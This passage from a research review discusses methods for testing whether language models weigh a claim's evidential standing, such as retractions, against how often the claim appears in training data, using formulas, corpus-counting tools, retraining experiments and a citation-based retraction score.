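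Training seems to have only a limited effect on whether current models recognize that a claim has been withdrawn. Even after pretraining, the models that Thelwall tested missed most well-known retractions, although the prompt may partly explain this. Slocum and colleagues also found that it made no difference whether the people and institutions in their documents were famous, invented or missing. This suggests that models may make little use of signs of credibility when they train on a claim, at least in fine-tuning.

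Wang and colleagues came closest to testing a remedy under pretraining conditions. They reran the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo 1B's original training with about 5% of the text replaced by Reddit documents, and masking worked in that setting. Similar runs could use retracted papers instead, with and without their retraction notices. These needn't be expensive, since each of Wang and colleagues' runs took at most 36 hours on up to four graphics cards.

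## How can one measure whether a model tracks evidential standing?

A fair test needs claims for which evidence and frequency favour different answers. Most well-supported claims are common, and many are also recent and formally written, so a model could get them right by relying on frequency, recency or formal style instead of evidence.

A simple formula shows why accuracy on such claims reveals so little. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. Suppose that a question has a current answer, which the evidence supports, and an old one, and that a model has learned both. Let

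log-odds of the current answer = a + b × log(n_current / n_old) + c × (difference in standing).

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds that the model gives the current answer. Each n is the number of times an answer appears in the training text. The difference in standing is the number of steps by which the current answer is better supported, such as one step from "moderate" to "high" on the GRADE scale. The coefficient b measures how strongly the model's answer depends on frequency, c measures how strongly it depends on standing, and a is any preference that remains when the answers are equal in both.

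If b is 0, extra copies of an answer make no difference. If c is 0, better evidence makes no difference unless it also makes the answer more common. With a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the model gives each answer in proportion to its frequency, which minimizes the training loss when nothing else on the pages distinguishes the answers.

If a = 0, b = 0.8 and c = 1.2, and the current answer is one step better supported, the two effects cancel out when 0.8 × log(n_old / n_current) = 1.2. This happens when the old answer is exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times as common, and above that ratio the old answer is favored. If the current answer were two steps better supported, the old one would have to be about 20 times as common to be favored.

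The table compares this model with two others, one that follows only frequency and one that follows only standing. It shows how often each gives the current answer when that answer is one step better supported:

| Model | Current answer ten times as common | Both equally common | Old answer ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both (b = 0.8, c = 1.2) | 95% | 77% | 34% |
| Follows only frequency (b = 1.32, c = 0) | 95% | 50% | 5% |
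| Follows only standing (b = 0, c = 3.04) | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If the better-supported answer were ten times as common in every question on a test, all three models would score 95%.

Ideally b would be close to 0. Independent reports are evidence, but a good rating of standing already reflects them, so further copies should add nothing. But real ratings are rough, so a small positive b could be reasonable if frequency carries some information missing from the ratings.

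### Crossing frequency with standing

A better test varies frequency and standing separately, so that it has common and rare claims of both high and low standing. A model that followed only frequency and a model that followed only standing would respond like this:

| | Common claim | Rare claim |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | Both models accept it | Only the standing model accepts it |
| Discredited | Only the frequency model accepts it | Neither model accepts it |

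The models disagree about rare, well-supported claims, but a wrong answer there may only mean that a real model never learned the claim.

Common but discredited claims, such as the old advice on peanuts, are more informative. A model has almost certainly learned a claim this common, so if it rejects the claim, it must be using something other than frequency. If it accepts the claim, it may be following frequency or may never have learned of the correction. A tester can check whether it learned of the correction by asking separately what the 2015 peanut trial found, or by asking for every answer the model can recall, as ElephantBench does.

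A claim belongs in this group only if the pages that assert it outnumber the pages that reject it. The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism may not qualify, because a model could reject it just by repeating a common debunking.

*The Synthetic Web* (2026) applies a similar design to models that search for information. It uses small artificial webs in which the number of articles a site publishes is independent of its credibility, so a model can't succeed by trusting the sites that publish the most. The main runs left out sites of medium credibility because models had trouble distinguishing them from the others in pilot tests. Excluding them makes the results clearer, but real disagreements between sources are often less clear-cut.

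### Estimating both effects at once

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula much like the one above to real language models. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil has the larger area. Brazil is much larger, but France appears about three times as often in the training text. Their formula predicts a model's choice from the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' counts in the training text, the logarithm of the ratio of the true values, and a constant for any tendency to pick the first or last name in the question. They asked about every pair in both orders so that the constant would measure only the effect of position.

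Countries that appear more often tend to be larger, so a model that always picked the more common name would often be right when asked which country is larger. At the earliest public checkpoint of OLMo 2 32B, frequency was the best predictor for 15 of 18 sets of questions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name was usually wrong.

Later in training, position often became the best predictor, and then the true values did on tasks that the model learned. On questions about area, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions never reached this last phase. Chan and colleagues also trained much smaller models themselves. Even late in training, these were more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

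Researchers could adapt Chan and colleagues' method by replacing a country's true area with a rating of a claim's evidential standing. They would also have to count claims, since the number of times "France" appears doesn't show how often any claim about its area is made. They would need pairs in which the better-supported claim is the rarer one, just as Chan and colleagues needed questions about the smaller country.

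### Counting claims in open training data

The easiest approach is to count how often each version of a claim appears in a public training collection and compare the counts with a model's answers. Infini-gram, a search engine for such collections, takes about 30 milliseconds to count exactly how many times a string appears. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this practical for larger collections by compressing the index to 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one server, and anyone can search the index through a website.

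Exact matching misses many copies of a text. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, points out that a copy with different punctuation doesn't count as a match, and that a 140-word paragraph typically returns no matches even when it comes from a famous novel. A broken index also returns no matches, which looks the same as a true zero, so Nik Khah began every batch of searches with a phrase certain to be in the corpus, "It is a truth universally acknowledged". *Counting Clues* (2025) reports that capital letters and leading spaces change infini-gram's counts, and that it finds two terms together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other.

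*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) partly solves the problem of finding reworded claims. It searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and allows for substituted, added or missing words, though its index takes up 21.6 terabytes. But similar wording can express a different claim. The program gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62, so a search for advice to wait until age three might also find pages that recommend another age.

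Neither program would count "the team" as a mention of the Buffalo Bills. The labelled copy of Wikipedia that Gottesman and colleagues made does count such mentions, and more than 97% of the passages it returned were relevant, compared with as few as 27% for string searches. However, labelling 3.6 billion tokens took eight high-end graphics chips five days, and at that rate 1.4 trillion tokens would take them more than five years.

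A document can also mention everything in a claim without stating it. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 read samples of documents that different search methods had matched to factual questions. Between 9.8% and 61.3% of the documents had enough information to answer the question, depending on the search method and the set of questions. For disputed claims, someone also has to check whether each document asserts the claim, rejects it or just reports that others believed it.

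Gracia could not count the papers in peS2o that cite a retracted paper after its retraction, because only 3 of 3,001 papers checked still had a reference section. Researchers can also start from a model's answer and use Liu, Blanton and colleagues' *OLMoTrace* (2025) to find word-for-word matches in the training data.

Even with perfect counts, common text would differ from rare text in ways other than frequency. Nik Khah reduced this problem by testing the same sentence on models from two families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. Their public training collections differ, so a sentence can be common in one and rare in the other. A typical sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick*, for instance, appeared about 100 times in OLMo's data and 10 times in Pythia's. Nik Khah checked whether the model trained on more copies of a sentence predicted it better. This comparison keeps the sentence's length, style and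 quality the same for both models.

The effect was tiny among 747 sentences from six novels. When Nik Khah compared sentences only within the same book, the rank correlation was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Comparing whole books gave −0.94, but this may only show that one model family predicts Melville's style better than the other does. The method stops working above about 1,000 copies, because sentences that common are famous and appear often in both collections.

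These results are about memorising sentences, not accepting claims, but a similar design could work for claims. Researchers could look for topics on which the old advice is more common in one collection and the new advice is more common in another, then compare the answers of models trained on each collection. They would need many topics, because the models also differ in ways unrelated to frequency.

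### Editing the data and training again

Counts can't show that particular documents caused an answer. Nadkarni and colleagues describe a way to test this without repeating the whole of pretraining:

1. Choose questions that the model first answers correctly at a particular checkpoint.
2. Find documents related to these questions in the text that the model read just before that checkpoint.
3. Edit or replace those documents, return to the previous checkpoint, and repeat that stretch of training with everything else in the same order.

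They tried this with OLMo 2, first replacing documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as France and Paris. These documents made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the text. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer would achieve. When they replaced every document that mentioned either part, the models didn't learn the facts, but this meant replacing 17% to 44% of the text. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case. So the replaced documents helped the models learn these facts, but counting only those that mention both parts misses much of what helped.

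This method could separate the effects of frequency and standing. One edited version of the text would contain more copies of the old claim and the same corrections, to test b in the formula. Another would contain the same number of copies but add retraction notices or better evidence, to test c. A third version could add equally long notices about something irrelevant, such as a change in an author's address, to check whether adding text has an effect regardless of its content.

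The edits can be small. In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues changed only the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions, and this reduced the model's gender bias. Similarly, replacing "three years" with "six months" in a page of peanut advice would change which version is more common but keep the page's style and topic the same.

Retraining a model for a short stretch takes modest compute. Each run covered 500 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 for the 7-billion one. But Nadkarni and colleagues had to repeat each run three to five times because even identical runs gave slightly different results. They also worked with early checkpoints and left earlier text unedited, so the effects might differ in a finished model. The method requires a developer to publish the training data, its order and the checkpoints, which the developers of leading chatbots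 don't do.

Larger edits can change more than the researcher intends. Chan and colleagues selected text so that every country appeared about equally often, which weakened the models' early reliance on frequency. But they warn that this might remove articles on American politics and add articles about tropical fruit in Madagascar, changing the topics as well as the counts.

### Building the training text

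Researchers who write the training text themselves can control how often each claim appears and what evidence comes with it. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* did this with mathematics problems, and Pham and colleagues did it with biographies of invented people. Neither experiment varied the evidence for a claim separately from how often the claim appeared.

A crossed version could use 400 invented drug trials. Half would appear in ten reports each and half in 1,000 each, and within each half, later text would confirm 100 trials and retract 100. The models couldn't have learned about these drugs beforehand, and the researchers would have exact counts. If a question had several wrong answers, they should compare the right answer with all of the wrong ones together, as the aggregate share does.

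Small models are cheaper to train. Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on about 1.1 billion tokens. But models this small didn't learn to compare countries from ordinary text, so the researchers had to add sentences that gave the right answers. The models never learned the task when these sentences made up 0.01% of the text, but they did at 0.1%. Similarly, a small model might ignore retractions only because it is too small or was trained on too few of them, so a negative result wouldn't show that larger models ignore them too.

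Invented text may also be too uniform. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned to accept false statements placed in their prompts. After training on 100 such statements, they accepted about 54% of new ones from the same generator but only about 16% of statements from two public datasets. With 4,000 training statements, the figures were 76% and 60%. Testing only on the generator's own statements would have made the effect look much more general than it was.

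Researchers should therefore check results from invented text on real claims. Chan and colleagues did something similar by looking for the same phases of learning in OLMo 2, which had trained on natural text. The phases appeared in largely the same order, which suggests that small experiments can predict some of what happens in larger models. Chan and colleagues did not change the larger models' training data, so they have no direct evidence that the data caused the phases there.

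### Controls

Whichever method researchers use, they should count paraphrases of a claim as well as exact copies, and count independent reports separately. They should also word each question in several ways, because a model may have memorised a particular sentence.

A false claim made by changing one word of a true one might be harder for the model to predict just because it sounds less natural. Nik Khah changed one word in sentences from novels, for example "house" to "cottage". The original was easier for the model to predict in more than 90% of pairs, and the gap was about the same whether the original had appeared once or 100 times in the training text. The preference therefore seems to come from the novelist's choice of words, not from memory. It would be safer to have the same person or program write both the true and false versions from scratch, and to include surprising truths and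 plausible misconceptions, as Wen and colleagues did.

If the better-supported claim in a test is always the newer one, a model that prefers recent text will seem to follow the evidence. The test should therefore include cases where the older claim is better supported, such as when a since-retracted paper contradicted an earlier, sound finding.

Researchers can also match each retracted paper with a sound paper of the same age. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) paired each of 800 papers retracted for fraud with an unretracted paper from the same journal and year, and 98% of the pairs also matched in topic. A study of frequency would need to match citation counts as well, since a heavily cited paper is mentioned much more often in training data.

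A test also needs sound papers to measure false alarms, since a model that called every paper retracted would catch every retraction. Some of the sound papers should be controversial, because Thelwall found very few false alarms on articles that were mostly ordinary. Labenbacher and colleagues added sound papers only after planning their study, and didn't ask the chatbots whether those papers had been retracted.

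Each retracted paper needs one question about its finding and another about its status. The combination of answers helps to show what went wrong:

| Answer about the finding | Answer about the paper | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Treats it as established | Not retracted | The model hasn't learned of the retraction or can't recall it |
| Treats it as established | Retracted | The model can recall the retraction but doesn't use it |
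| Treats it as doubtful | Retracted | The model may be using the retraction |
| Treats it as doubtful | Not retracted | The model has some other reason for doubt, such as contrary studies |

The second row isn't always a mistake, because other studies may still support a retracted paper's finding. Experts therefore have to rate each finding's standing separately from the paper's status, and should do so before seeing any model's answers.

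The order of the questions also matters. Labenbacher and colleagues asked all five of their questions about a paper in one chat, ending with why it had been retracted. That question tells the chatbot that the paper was retracted, so it could respond by inventing a plausible reason. Asking each question in a new chat would keep one question from hinting at the answer to another. Asking the same leading question about sound papers would show how often a chatbot accepts a retraction that never happened.

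### A score for citing retracted papers

In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan proposes a simpler measure for systems that cite their sources, called the retraction-aware score:

R_a = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / max(1, citations that support a claim).

If an answer has 20 citations that support its claims, and three are to retracted papers with no warning about the retraction, its score is 1 − 3/20, or 0.85. Mentioning a retracted paper as part of a subject's history doesn't lower the score. The denominator leaves out citations that don't support a claim, so a system gains less by padding its answer with irrelevant references. A tester can identify retracted papers from Retraction Watch's database and from Crossref, a registry of publication records.

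Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the scientific literature would often score about 0.998, because so little of that literature is retracted. If two in every 1,000 papers a system cites are retracted and it never checks for retractions, its overall score is 1 − 2/1,000, or 0.998, while a system that checked every paper would score 1. If a typical answer has ten citations, about 98% of the first system's answers will cite no retracted papers and get a perfect score.

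The average score on ordinary questions therefore hardly distinguishes a careful system from a careless one. Chauhan points out that the score becomes informative on contested or fraud-prone subjects, where retracted papers are more common. If a fifth of the relevant papers were retracted and a careless system cited them in that proportion, it would score 0.8.

The score covers only citations, so a chatbot that repeats a retracted finding from memory, with no citations, scores 1. A chatbot that cites the 1998 peanut report as current advice also scores 1, because nobody retracted the report. The score doesn't separate frequency from standing either, but researchers could calculate it separately for retracted papers that later articles often cite without a warning and for those that later articles rarely cite. If a system warned about the rarely cited papers much more often, even when it could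 find the retraction notices for both groups equally easily, frequency would probably be affecting its answers.
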